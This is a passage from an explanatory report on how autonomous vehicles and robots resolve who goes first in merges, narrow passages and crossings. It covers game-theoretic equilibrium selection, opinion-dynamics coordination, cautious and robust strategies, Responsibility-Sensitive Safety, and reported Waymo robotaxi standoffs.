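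Siebinga and colleagues doubt that game theory describes what such drivers are doing. A driver who continuously maximised utility would adjust the pedals smoothly. These drivers picked a level of acceleration, held it for a while, then abruptly changed it, as if each plan only had to be good enough. In the researchers' alternative model, a driver predicts the other car's path from its recent motion and replans when the perceived risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. Simulated pairs collided in 29 of 990 trials, compared with 28 for real pairs, and their average gap was 4.8 m, compared with 4.5 m for real pairs. The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same drivers and chose ten other settings by hand.

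The model also reproduces a kind of misunderstanding that occurred between the human drivers. In two of its trials, the left driver accelerated, then changed its plan and braked. By then the right driver had begun to brake in response to the acceleration, so both were slowing and the left car had to stop completely. In the human trials, such reversals led either to a collision or to a smaller change of speed. Drivers who watch each other can therefore still miscommunicate, because each may be responding to a plan the other has just abandoned.

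### How recent planners choose an equilibrium

Naidja and colleagues designed a planner that can find an equilibrium in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. It scores each pair of trajectories by adding up how much each driver could gain by switching alone. At an equilibrium, neither driver can gain this way, so the score is zero. The planner starts with many random pairs and gradually moves them towards the best ones found so far, until one has a score close to zero.

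In the merge, a score like this would correctly rule out A driving at 17.5 m/s and B at 15 m/s, because A could lower its cost by 1.66 by dropping behind. But the score would be zero for every equilibrium, whichever car is in front and however the two divide the effort. Which equilibrium the program finds therefore depends on its random search. Naidja and colleagues ran the solver 100 times at each of four problem sizes. They report that it consistently reached an equilibrium, but they don't say whether it was always the same one.

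The planner also ran on a test track, where a self-driving Renault Zoé and a human-driven car approached an intersection from opposite directions and both turned left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s and crossed after the other car had cleared the area. In the other, the human driver was still far away and the Zoé went first. Both runs were successful, but the cars' positions made the order fairly clear, so neither run tested what the planner would do in an evenly matched encounter.

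*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stability test to choose between equilibria. The autonomous car on the slip road can merge or yield, and the nearest car on the main road can accelerate or yield. The payoffs combine travel time, comfort and safety, with weights that depend on how aggressive each driver is. An equation then raises the probability of whichever action currently gives each driver the higher payoff. A pair of actions is stable if the probabilities return to it after a small disturbance.

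Stability rules out the mixed equilibrium, but it can't determine which of two strict equilibria will occur, since both are stable. In the debris game with the published payoffs, the equation leads to Move/Pass if X starts out accelerating half the time and Y passing half the time. It leads to Accelerate/Stay if X starts out accelerating 80 per cent of the time and Y passing 5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues give no rule for a merge in which two pairs of actions are stable. Their payoffs penalise the cars if both press ahead or both hold back, which makes it more likely that both orders will be stable.

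The planner had no collisions in 100 simulated tests and drove more smoothly than three other planners, which collided in 0, 1 and 6 per cent of the tests. However, the cars on the main road followed a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car in front, with different settings for aggressive and cautious drivers, rather than running planners of their own. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, object to such tests because these simple driver models are known to misrepresent how people behave.

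Liu and colleagues' planner can change its choice in response to other drivers. In one simulation, it accelerated to test whether an aggressive driver on the main road would let it in. Half a second later that driver accelerated too, so the planner revised its estimate of the driver and merged in front of a more cautious one further back.

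## Reading the other vehicle and deciding during the encounter

A driver who doesn't know who will go first often watches the other car for a moment and then adapts. Planning software can do the same by comparing the other car's movement with the movement expected under each equilibrium. The payoff table doesn't show which equilibrium the other car is following, but the car's movement in the first second or two of the encounter may, provided it already reflects a decision.

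### Treating the equilibrium as a hidden fact

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, developed an early version of this idea for a robot moving among people. Everyone wants to reach a goal with little effort and without a collision. The robot knows all of these costs, but it doesn't know which equilibrium the people are following. It works this out as follows:

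1. It makes many random guesses about how everybody will move and solves the game from each one. Different guesses lead a local solver to different equilibria, so this produces a varied set of candidates.
2. Every tenth of a second, it updates each candidate and predicts where everyone should be next.
3. It multiplies each candidate's weight by how probable the observed movement was under that candidate.
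4. It merges candidates that have turned out to be the same equilibrium.
5. It carries out its own part of the candidate with the highest weight.

The robot follows the most likely candidate equilibrium because people usually wouldn't act out an average of several equilibria. For example, the average of passing on the left and passing on the right is walking straight into the other person.

The earlier merge shows how quickly the weights can change. Cars A and B are both going 15 m/s, and A watches B. If A is to go first, B should slow to 12.86 m/s, and if B is to go first, it should stay at 15 m/s. After a tenth of a second, the two predictions differ by only 21 cm, which is less than the typical error of about 32 cm that Peters and colleagues allow for. But if B slows exactly as predicted, the weight of "A first" relative to "B first" grows by a factor of about 1.26 every tenth of a second,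 and after one second the odds are ten to one.

With two players whose paths crossed, Peters and colleagues found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of crossing. The player who went first did slightly better than the one who waited, so neither equilibrium was better for both. With three players, they found eight. Six were the possible orders of crossing. In the other two, all three players kept moving and circled one another, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Circling was best for all three, but players who had agreed to choose the best outcome would still have had to choose a direction.

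In 100 simulations with three players, the robot predicted everyone's movements more accurately than a version that assumed a random equilibrium. The improvement was largest in the middle of the ten-second forecast, because both versions knew the players' current positions and destinations. In another comparison, also with 100 simulations, the robot acted on its predictions, which lowered all three players' costs compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. With five players, the robot itself benefited even more, because a random choice was less likely to fit with what the others were doing.

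Solving the three-player game from scratch took 50 milliseconds on average, and updating a solution took just under 2. With 50 candidates on a single processor thread, each round of updates takes about a tenth of a second, which is just fast enough. But the initial solutions take about 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels more than 37 metres. With five players and 150 candidates, a full update took 19.7 seconds. The average fell to 3.2 seconds as candidates merged or dropped out, which was still about 30 times too slow, though running the calculations in parallel would help.

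The robot also can't recognise an equilibrium that it never sampled. In *MultiNash-PF*, Bhatt, Askari and colleagues (2024) tested a game with six equilibria, in which two agents swap places around an obstacle. The agents can pass on opposite sides of the obstacle in two ways, or both use the same side, with two choices of side and two possible orders. Random starting guesses kept leading the solver to equilibria it had already found, so finding all six took about 19 runs and 6.7 seconds on average. When Bhatt and colleagues first made a rough search for promising trajectories and then ran the solver once for each equilibrium, it took 3.4 seconds. Many programs still compute only one equilibrium. In the driver simulator of *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), who passes first can depend on the solver's starting guess.

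### When there is nothing to discover yet

Peters and colleagues assume that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium, through subtle cues that a robot would miss, and that the robot only has to follow it. In their simulations, the program ensured this agreement by choosing one equilibrium and moving all the people accordingly. Krusniak and colleagues call a similar arrangement a "shared brain", in which one calculation provides every player's plan. When there is only one other driver, the assumption made by Peters and colleagues becomes that this driver has already chosen an equilibrium or will take the lead in choosing one.

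The assumption also held when Bhatt and colleagues tested their method with a real person. A small wheeled robot and a person swapped places ten times without colliding. The robot stayed uncommitted until the person's path was clearly closer to one equilibrium than to the other, and then followed that one. But the experimenters had told the person which way to go each time, so the person always had a definite plan for the robot to discover.

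If both cars use such a method, each may be reacting to a choice the other hasn't settled on. Suppose both approach the merge at 15 m/s. Each detects the other holding its speed, infers that the other is going first, and slows to 12.86 m/s. Each then detects the other slowing, infers that the other is yielding, and returns to 15 m/s. If their measurements are identical, they keep switching speeds at the same time and arrive together. A small difference in measurement could lead one car to go and the other to yield, but the method doesn't ensure that this happens in time.

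### Admissible and robust actions

In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a strategy for encounters in which each car may be waiting to see what the other does. They cite news reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking each other in narrow junctions and car parks.

Qi and colleagues start with a set of admissible joint actions, the pairs of actions that count as success. At the debris, these could be Move/Pass and Accelerate/Stay. They call an action rational if it belongs to at least one admissible pair, and robust if it forms an admissible pair with every rational action of the other car. All four actions at the debris are rational, but none is robust, because each forms an admissible pair with only one of the other car's actions. If the designers also accepted Move/Stay, the two cautious actions, Move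 and Stay, would become robust.

When a car has no robust action, knowing a little about the other car can provide one. In the merge, where the car in front must be at least 7/6 times as fast as the car behind, A has no speed that is safe whatever B does. Suppose A learns only whether B is driving faster or slower than 15 m/s. If B is faster, A can safely merge behind it at 12.86 m/s or less. If B is slower, A can safely merge in front at 17.5 m/s or more.

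This safety takes the cars further from their preferred speeds than necessary. If both cars use the method and prefer 15 m/s, the car in front drives at 17.5 m/s and the car behind at 12.86 m/s, because each allows for every speed in the other's half of the range. The sum of their squared differences from the preferred speed is about four times as high as in the equilibrium where that sum is smallest.

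### Why identical strategies fail in a symmetric state

Qi and colleagues formally state the problem from the one-lane bridge example, that identical software can't give identical cars different roles. Let *s* be a state that describes both cars, and let τ(*s*) be the same state with the cars swapped. Two strategies, σ₁ and σ₂, are identical if σ₁(*s*) = σ₂(τ(*s*)) in every state, so either car would do the same thing if it had the same view. In a symmetric state, swapping the cars changes nothing, so τ(*s*) = *s*. Then σ₁(*s*) = σ₂(*s*), and both cars take the same action.

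In their example, two robots start in the same zone, with one charging bay to the left and another to the right. Each bay has room for one robot, so the only pairs of choices that work are left/right and right/left. If the robots use identical strategies, they can both go left, both go right or both stay put, but they can't split up. Remembering the encounter doesn't help if it has been symmetric so far.

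The robots could avoid this if each followed the rule "go left if the other goes right, and right if the other goes left". Only the two admissible pairs are consistent with both robots following this rule. But each robot has to know the other's action before it chooses its own, which is the same circularity that made two programs simulate each other endlessly.

Designers can break the symmetry in advance. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) describes a way to make one equilibrium attract the players' strategies while the other becomes unstable. But if the two equilibria are mirror images, the designer still has to choose a convention, such as which player concedes. Qi and colleagues instead let small differences between the cars determine the choice during the encounter.

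### How two opinions move apart

Each car keeps a number *z*, which Qi and colleagues call its opinion. In a merge, a positive opinion means going first and a negative one means yielding. The equation that changes these numbers comes from a model of how groups form opinions, which Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020) presented in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*. For two cars that need opposite roles and have no prior preference, it is:

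d*z*₁/d*t* = −*d* *z*₁ + ρ tanh(κ(*z*₁ − *z*₂))

d*z*₂/d*t* = −*d* *z*₂ + ρ tanh(κ(*z*₂ − *z*₁))

The first term on the right pulls each opinion back towards zero at a rate set by *d*. The second pushes the opinions apart. The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large, so the push is bounded. The constant κ sets how sensitive the push is to the difference between the opinions, and ρ, which Qi and colleagues call "attention", sets the push's overall strength.

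Adding the two equations cancels the pushes, so the sum of the opinions always shrinks. Subtracting one from the other shows that a small difference between the opinions grows at the rate 2κρ − *d*. If ρ is greater than *d*/(2κ), this rate is positive and the neutral point, where both opinions are zero, is unstable. The only stable outcomes are then the two in which the opinions have opposite signs.

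In the charging-bay example, all three constants are 3, so attention is well above its critical value of 0.5. Suppose the opinions start at 0.010 and 0.009, so both cars lean very slightly towards going first. The second car's opinion turns negative after about 0.16 seconds. After 0.6 seconds, the opinions are about 0.5 and −0.5, and they then settle close to 1 and −1. If the second car had started slightly higher than the first, the roles would have reversed.

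If the opinions start exactly equal, their difference stays at zero and the cars never take different roles. The strategy is therefore consistent with the formal result, since identical programs in identical circumstances still act alike. It works because real circumstances are never quite identical, and the equation magnifies tiny differences in measurement until the cars' roles differ.

Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, had already used this kind of equation for two simulated cars approaching a pair of toll booths. They started the cars with slightly non-zero opinions so that they couldn't remain undecided for ever. In their version, the payoffs determine how strongly the opinions affect each other. While the cars were far away, both booths were worth the same and no opinion formed. Once the choice began to affect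 the payoffs, both cars quickly chose a booth and passed through safely.

### The merging and corridor trials

To use the equations, each car needs the other's opinion. Cars could transmit their opinions by radio, but Qi and colleagues estimate them from movement. In their merging trials, the car using the strategy measured the other's recent speed and compared it with the middle of the possible range. It then shifted its own opinion towards the opposite role and chose the robust speed closest to its preferred speed.

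In 100 trials, the other car held a random constant speed. In another 100, it used the same strategy as the merging car but had a random prior preference for one role. Every merge was safe. Qi and colleagues also simulated a car that kept switching between high and low speeds, and the merging car adapted each time. But the cars in these trials could change speed instantly. A real car may not be able to brake or accelerate hard enough after a late change of decision.

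A harder test used a corridor too narrow for two vehicles to pass, with a space at the side where one could pull in. Qi and colleagues represented the area as a three-by-three grid in which each vehicle could move forward, back, left or right, or wait. A vehicle gained 20 points for reaching its goal and lost 1 for each step and 100 for a collision. Standard methods for solving such games select one equilibrium in each state. Qi and colleagues instead kept every equilibrium in which neither vehicle randomises and averaged their values. Most states had one or two such equilibria. The researchers assumed that the calculation would converge, which is not guaranteed in games of this kind.

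They then compared four strategies. Two always followed a particular equilibrium, A or B, which differ in which vehicle pulls aside. The third gave priority to whichever vehicle was closer to the contested area. The fourth was the opinion strategy, with random prior preferences. The table shows the percentage of successful encounters in 100 runs of each pairing.

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 follows A | Vehicle 2 follows B | Vehicle 2 uses priority rule | Vehicle 2 uses opinions |
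|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **Follows B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Uses priority rule** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **Uses opinions** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The zeros result purely from equilibrium mismatch. The priority rule succeeded in only 48 to 65 per cent of encounters with a fixed strategy, because it did not account for what the other vehicle had committed to. When both vehicles used the rule, it succeeded in 76 per cent of encounters. The failures happened when the vehicles were almost equally close, so that noise and delay could lead them to different conclusions, as in the earlier example with a sharp 100-metre limit.

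The opinion strategy had no failures in any of its seven pairings. A brief misreading shifts an opinion only slightly, and the opinion then usually returns to the same stable outcome, whereas a misreading near the threshold of a sharp rule reverses the decision. After seven hundred successes, the failure rate in this corridor is probably below about half a per cent, though even that would be far too high on a public road. A priority rule with a buffer or a final tie-breaker would have made the comparison more demanding.

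In another of Qi and colleagues' simulations, two robot arms sorted cubes across the same table, and adapting worked better than having a permanent leader. The arms succeeded in all 20 trials with the opinion strategy. When one arm always had priority, they succeeded in 11, partly because the other arm kept waiting if the leader was delayed. With neither priority nor opinions, they succeeded in 3.

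### What the vehicles must already share

The proof behind these results assumes that both vehicles know the set of admissible pairs, how to divide their actions between the two opinions, and whether their opinions should match or differ. Qi and colleagues compare this shared knowledge to the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience. The vehicles therefore still need a convention, but it only has to determine which outcomes are acceptable, not which of them will happen.

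The cars at the debris can cope with some disagreement about which equilibria are acceptable. Suppose X accepts only Accelerate/Stay, because passing is illegal, while Y accepts both equilibria. X accelerates, and Y sees this and waits. But if Y accepts only Move/Pass, neither car will adapt and they crash, like the mismatched vehicles in the corridor.

If the cars transmit their opinions, they also have to use the same labels. When two oncoming cars each keep to their own left, their choices are the same if labelled "left" or "right" but opposite if labelled by compass direction. If one car tries to make its opinion the opposite of the other's while the other tries to make them equal, no pair of opinions satisfies both. With all the constants at 3, the opinions would cycle forever. Reading movement avoids this problem because each car can see which side of the road the other is using, whatever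 their software calls it.

The other car must also be willing to take part in an admissible outcome. This excludes a driver who wants a collision, but it allows one who never gives way. An adaptive car will accommodate such a driver every time, which gives manufacturers a reason to build stubborn cars. Suppose two adaptive cars settle on each of the debris game's equilibria half the time. With the published payoffs, and X's first, the manufacturers face this choice:

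| | Y adapts | Y always passes |
|---|---|---|
| **X adapts** | 6.5, 4.5 | 6, 6 |
| **X always accelerates** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, so mutual adaptation is not an equilibrium, and a regulator might have to require it.

A car can also gain an advantage without being completely stubborn. In one simulation by Hu and colleagues, car 2 cut in front of car 1, which then went through its less preferred toll booth. When car 1 instead planned its movements to account for their effect on both cars' opinions, it went through its preferred booth.

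The guarantee covers only two vehicles with two options. Three cars can't all have opposite opinions, because at least two of the three signs must match. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the equation no longer ensures compatible roles when there are more than two vehicles. In their simulation of ten vehicles in a network of narrow streets, all reached their goals, but the simulation assumed that each vehicle met at most one other at a time. The method of Peters and colleagues can represent the eight equilibria of a three-player encounter, but someone else must choose among them.

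### When both adapt at once

The opinion equation is meant for two cars that adapt at the same time, but it works best when each knows the other's current opinion. A car that has to infer the other's opinion from movement learns it after a delay. With all the constants at 3, a delay of more than about 0.13 seconds can make the sum of the opinions grow instead of shrink near the neutral point, so both cars may lean towards going and then both towards yielding.

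Pedestrians have this problem when they meet head-on and repeatedly step to the same side. Siebinga (2024) reproduced it in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, using a risk-threshold model like the one for merging drivers. The simulated pedestrians needed about half a second to detect a change in each other's movement. The repeated dodging occurred when both started in the middle of the pavement and had the same tolerance for risk.

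Siebinga also varied which side the pedestrians expected each other to use, running 100 simulations of each situation. Matching expectations made the dodging less common, and opposed ones made it more common. The pedestrians planned the same way in both cases, so a shared convention helped even though they were already watching each other and adapting.

At the debris, X's cautious action is to keep its present speed and Y's is to stay where it is, so a cautious car looks the same as one that hasn't decided yet. If both wait for a sign, each may conclude that the other is being cautious, and X then accelerates just as Y pulls out. In a merge, by contrast, a car that yields has to slow down, and the other driver can see that.

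### When time runs out

Qi and colleagues assume that the opinions settle before the cars have to act, and that the situation doesn't change before then. How quickly the opinions settle depends on the attention setting. They recommend setting attention just above its critical value and note that a higher setting speeds up the process. In the example with all the constants at 3, a difference of 0.001 between the opinions grows to 0.1 in about 0.3 seconds. If attention is 0.6, slightly above the critical value of 0.5, the same growth takes 7.7 seconds. That is too slow for the merge, where slowing down alone stops being enough after 2.7 seconds.

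If time runs out while both opinions are close to zero, each car still has to act on the sign of its own opinion. If the signs match, both cars go or both yield. The proof doesn't apply to such cases, so the designer has to provide a fallback.

Stopping, the obvious choice, can make a vehicle harder to read. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that met two groups of people in a transit hall and halted in their path. The people stopped too, because it wasn't clear whether they should wait for the robot or go first. After a few seconds, one group walked round it to the left and the other to the right. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they reached it.

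## Cautious action and its costs

The cleaning robot in the transit hall confused people by stopping, but it didn't run into anyone. A car that can't predict the other car can make a similar trade by choosing its security action, which is the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The risk-averse behaviour that Phan-Minh and colleagues suggest for the debris game amounts to this. To find each car's security action, compare the lowest payoff that each action could bring:

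| Action | If the other car is cautious | If the other car is bold | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X moves** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **X accelerates** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y stays** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Y passes** | 6 | 0 | 0 |

X's security action is to keep its speed, which guarantees it 6. Y's is to stay, which guarantees it 3, or 5 after the correction. Game theorists call these guaranteed amounts security levels.

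To find its security action, a car only has to rank its own outcomes and can ignore the other car's preferences. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, count this small information requirement among the rule's advantages. Another advantage is that the rule guarantees a player at least its security level whatever the other player does. Players who take their actions from different equilibria can both end up below their security levels, as X and Y do when they crash.

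The rule doesn't help when every action can end badly. In the left/right game, left and right both have a worst payoff of 0, so both are security actions. Tossing a coin guarantees an average payoff of one half, but the vehicles can still collide. The merge with a minimum speed of 10 m/s has the same problem.

Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, traces the rule to von Neumann, who allowed for an opponent that wants to inflict a loss. This precaution is sensible in a zero-sum game, and Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, note that the resulting solution is generally thought satisfactory there. In the two-vehicle game, however, Y gains nothing by hurting X. Ismail reports that game theorists consider the rule too defensive when interests are not strictly opposed, because a player who follows it ignores the other's preferences.

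### Equilibria that are no better than caution

Caution compares well with the debris game's mixed equilibrium. When both cars randomise, X averages 6 and Y averages 3, which are their security levels. They also crash in one encounter in fourteen.

Harsanyi called a game "unprofitable" if its equilibrium gives the players no more than they could guarantee by being cautious. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, he argued that rational players should then choose their security strategies. Aumann and Maschler leaned toward the same view in 1972, and in 1985 Aumann wrote that it was "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

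The mixed equilibrium is also fragile, because X's average payoff depends on Y passing exactly one time in seven. If Y passes one time in four, X averages only 5.25 by accelerating and about 5.6 by accelerating half the time, but still gets 6 by always keeping its speed.

The debris game as a whole is not unprofitable, because Move/Pass gives Y more than its security level and Accelerate/Stay gives X more than its own. The argument applies more directly to identical cars at the one-lane bridge. If their programs can't tell the cars apart, both must use the same probabilities, and in the only equilibrium where they do, each car goes half the time. Each then averages 1, which it could have had by waiting, and both drive onto the bridge in a quarter of encounters.

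People don't reliably play either the equilibrium strategy or the security strategy. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two such games, and neither strategy accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* describes an experiment in which players set the probability of each action themselves. Their play differed greatly from both strategies, but a model in which people choose better actions more often, though not always the best one, predicted the averages well. Nobody in these experiments risked a crash, so drivers may be more careful. Even so, the results give little reason to design a car that relies on other drivers being cautious.

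### Relying on the other car's caution

Counting on Move/Stay would be dangerous because it is not an equilibrium. A car that expects the other to be cautious does better by acting boldly.

Suppose a regulator announces that all cars must be cautious in such encounters. A car that obeys is safe, whatever it expects the other car to do. But a manufacturer might treat the announcement as information about how other cars will behave and program its own to respond optimally. If both manufacturers do this, X accelerates because it expects Y to wait, Y pulls out because it expects X to keep its speed, and they crash. Caution is therefore safe only if the car is committed to it, even when it correctly predicts that the other car will be cautious.

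Ismail tried to make the rule less defensive by having players assume that their opponents pursue their own interests. In his version, the players consider a tentative agreement on an outcome. Each rates it by the lowest payoff it could get if it kept its part while the other either did the same or switched to something more profitable for itself. Applied to the debris game, this gives the following ratings:

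| Tentative agreement | Profitable switches | X's rating | Y's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move/Stay** | X to accelerate, Y to pass | 6 | 3 |
| **Move/Pass** | None | 6 | 6 |
| **Accelerate/Stay** | None | 7 | 3 |
| **Accelerate/Pass** | X to move, Y to stay | 0 | 0 |

An outcome is a maximin equilibrium if no other outcome improves one player's rating without lowering the other's. Only Move/Pass and Accelerate/Stay meet this condition; Move/Stay does not. Once each car assumes that the other is self-interested, the choice of action is therefore ambiguous again.

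The ratings also show why Move/Stay can seem safer than it is. Either car can break that agreement without hurting the other, and the cars crash only if both break it.

If only one car is cautious and the other knows it, they reach one of the two strict equilibria, so nothing is wasted. A right-of-way rule can be seen as an instruction to one car to be cautious so that the other doesn't have to be.

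Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which two cautious players, each following the security rule, both do better than they would in any Nash equilibrium. They also prove that this advantage can survive small changes in the payoffs only if at least one player has three or more actions, whereas X and Y have only two each.

### Guarding against small surprises

The security action protects a car against anything the other might do, while a Nash equilibrium protects it only if the other does exactly what it should. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, define a compromise called a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player prepares for limited departures from the other's strategy. A number ε sets the limit. Each player's reasoning goes as follows:

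1. Start from the strategy that the other player uses in the equilibrium.
2. Consider every strategy within a distance ε of it. In the example below, this means shifting up to ε of the probability from one action to another.
3. For each of your own strategies, find the worst average payoff that any of these departures could cause.
4. Choose the strategy whose worst average is highest.

In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy maximizes its worst-case payoff, given that the other player may depart from its own equilibrium strategy by up to ε. When ε is zero, neither player considers any departures, so this is a Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough to include everything the other player could do, both players use security strategies.

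Lanzetti and colleagues measure distance by optimal transport, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between actions. A designer can therefore count some switches between actions as larger than others. They prove that a robust equilibrium exists whenever the usual conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium hold, and that finding one is in the same complexity class as finding a mixed Nash equilibrium.

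Their main example is a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In slides with the same title as the paper, Dörfler (2026), one of its authors, gives these payoffs, with the car's first:

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car maintains speed** | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
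| **Car decelerates** | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| **Car stops** | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

Maintain/Wait and Stop/Cross are strict Nash equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium. The car's security action is to stop, and the pedestrians' is to wait. If both take these actions, each yields to the other and neither moves, which Lanzetti and colleagues call a gridlock.

Most drivers would probably slow down while the family waits. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family waits, the car gets 10 by maintaining its speed and only 9 by slowing. The security rule also excludes it.

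Suppose the car guards against a probability of up to ε that the family crosses after all. Its worst-case average payoff is 10 − 60ε if it maintains its speed, 9 − 14ε if it decelerates and 0 if it stops. Decelerating is the best of the three when ε is between 1/46 (about 0.02) and 9/14 (about 0.64).

The family's caution removes the other equilibrium. If the car is supposed to stop, the family guards against a chance of up to ε that it will drive on at full speed. Crossing then gives them 10 − 110ε at worst, compared with −1 for waiting, so they wait once ε exceeds 0.1. Decelerate/Wait is then the only robust equilibrium until ε reaches 0.64. Lanzetti and colleagues report nearly the same limits from their computer solution: Decelerate/Wait first appears at 0.03, is the only robust equilibrium from 0.11 to 0.65, and is then replaced by Stop/Wait.

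Slowing down reduces the car's payoff only slightly when the family behaves as expected, and even a small chance that they won't can make it the better choice. If 3 per cent of families cross unexpectedly, a car that slows averages about 8.6, and one that maintains its speed averages 8.2.

The penalty for hitting the family at low speed is smaller than the story suggests, though. The car loses only 5, half of what it gains from an unhindered drive, on the grounds that emergency manoeuvres are still possible at that speed. With these payoffs, the car would still slow down rather than stop if there were a 60 per cent chance of the family stepping into the road. If both of the car's collision payoffs were a hundred times worse, Decelerate/Wait would never be the only robust equilibrium. The car would stop whenever ε was above about 0.018, and the family would cross in front of it until ε reached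 0.1.

Lanzetti and colleagues also found that preparing for surprises can benefit both players, even when no surprises occur. One of their test games has the same pattern of payoffs as the debris game. Contributing to a shared project gives a player 0.6 whatever the other does, while not contributing gives 1 if the other contributes and 0 if neither does. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player does not contribute 40 per cent of the time and averages 0.6, the same payoff that contributing guarantees. With ε at 0.2, each fails to contribute only 20 per cent of the time. Both average 0.64, and the project fails in 4 per cent of games instead of 16.

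In the debris game, the method can select one of the two strict equilibria. With the published payoffs, X stops accelerating once it guards against a chance of more than one in seven that Y will pass, while Y stops passing only once it guards against a chance of more than one in two that X will accelerate. When ε is between one in seven and one in two, X is cautious and Y is not, so only the Move/Pass equilibrium remains.

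But the selection depends on the payoff numbers, which aren't in the specifications. Correcting Y's payoff for staying lowers its limit to one in six, almost the same as X's. If a crash is worth −1,000 to each car, both limits are close to one in a thousand, and any larger ε leads to Move/Stay. The car approaching the family could compromise because it had an intermediate action, but X and Y have none as Phan-Minh and colleagues describe them.

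### Safety rules for disputed right of way

Designers can also build in caution by limiting what a car's planner may do, whatever its utilities. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS defines safe distances for different traffic situations and a proper response, usually braking, when the distance becomes too short.

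One of its principles is that right of way is "given, not taken". A car that has priority under traffic law can't use that to justify a collision. For example, a driver whose light turns green must not ignore a car still in the junction. If two cars both claim priority, each must still respond to the other's actual movement and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

Under RSS, the safe distance between two cars facing each other in the same lane is long enough for both to stop. It allows for each car's response time, during which the car may speed up, and then for braking at a minimum rate or harder. That minimum is higher for the car on the wrong side of the road.

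Suppose X is driving at 15 m/s when Y, an oncoming car, pulls into its lane at 5 m/s. Each car has half a second to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. X must then brake at 3 m/s² or more, and Y at 4 m/s² or more. X needs up to 50.4 m to stop and Y up to 7.3 m, so the safe distance is about 58 m. If Y is still in X's lane when the gap shrinks to 58 m, both cars must brake. If neither accelerates during the response time, they stop about 7 m apart.

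Both cars have obeyed the rules, but they are now stopped, facing each other beside the debris. RSS is designed to guarantee that cars which respond properly will not collide, provided that their perception is accurate and others stay within the assumed limits. It doesn't guarantee that either car will make progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the rules to permit normal, assertive driving, but a car can also comply with them by staying parked.

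A reliable safety system also changes the incentives in the game. Suppose it turns every crash at the debris into a safe stop. X then scores (1, 1, 0) when both cars are bold, because it has avoided a collision and obeyed the law but made no good progress. Y scores (1, 0, 0), because it has also broken the law. With the correct binary conversion, the table becomes:

| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
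| **X moves** | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **X accelerates** | 7, 5 | 6, 4 |

X now gains by accelerating if Y stays and does no worse if Y passes. Y would still rather wait than get stuck in the wrong lane. Move/Pass is still an equilibrium, but no longer a strict one, and a cautious Y would expect X to accelerate. If X also has a comfort rule that a sudden stop would break, both equilibria are strict again and the original ambiguity returns, with less at stake.

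### What waiting costs

If both cars are cautious at the debris, Y loses only a few seconds. If X is 60 m away and driving at 15 m/s, it reaches Y in 4 seconds, and Y can then pass in an empty lane. A line of oncoming cars makes the wait longer, but Y can go once the line ends.

If both cars wait at the one-lane bridge, they still face the same conflict, so identical programs will wait again. The same can happen in a narrow corridor or on a street with parked cars on both sides. The simplified payoff tables give each car 1 for mutual caution in both games, although the delay lasts seconds at the debris and could be endless at the bridge.

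Random delays can end the deadlock, but shortening the average wait raises the risk that both cars start together. If each waiting car has a 10 per cent chance of starting in any given second, at least one will start after about 5 seconds on average, and there is about a 5 per cent chance that both will start together. If the probability is 1 per cent, the chance of a simultaneous start falls to about 0.5 per cent, but the average wait grows to about 50 seconds. Cars that start slowly enough to stop again can use the higher probability, because a simultaneous start then leads to another attempt instead of a crash.

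While the two cars wait, traffic can also build up behind them, and a payoff table for two players leaves out the drivers in that queue.

### Standoffs between robotaxis

Videos from two American cities show Waymo driverless taxis apparently stuck in front of each other.

On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user in San Francisco filmed three Waymo cars blocking a residential dead-end street. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of them appeared to have hit each other, and that the third, coming from the other direction, seemed to have stopped when it detected them. Residents couldn't drive out, and a Waymo employee came to deal with the cars.

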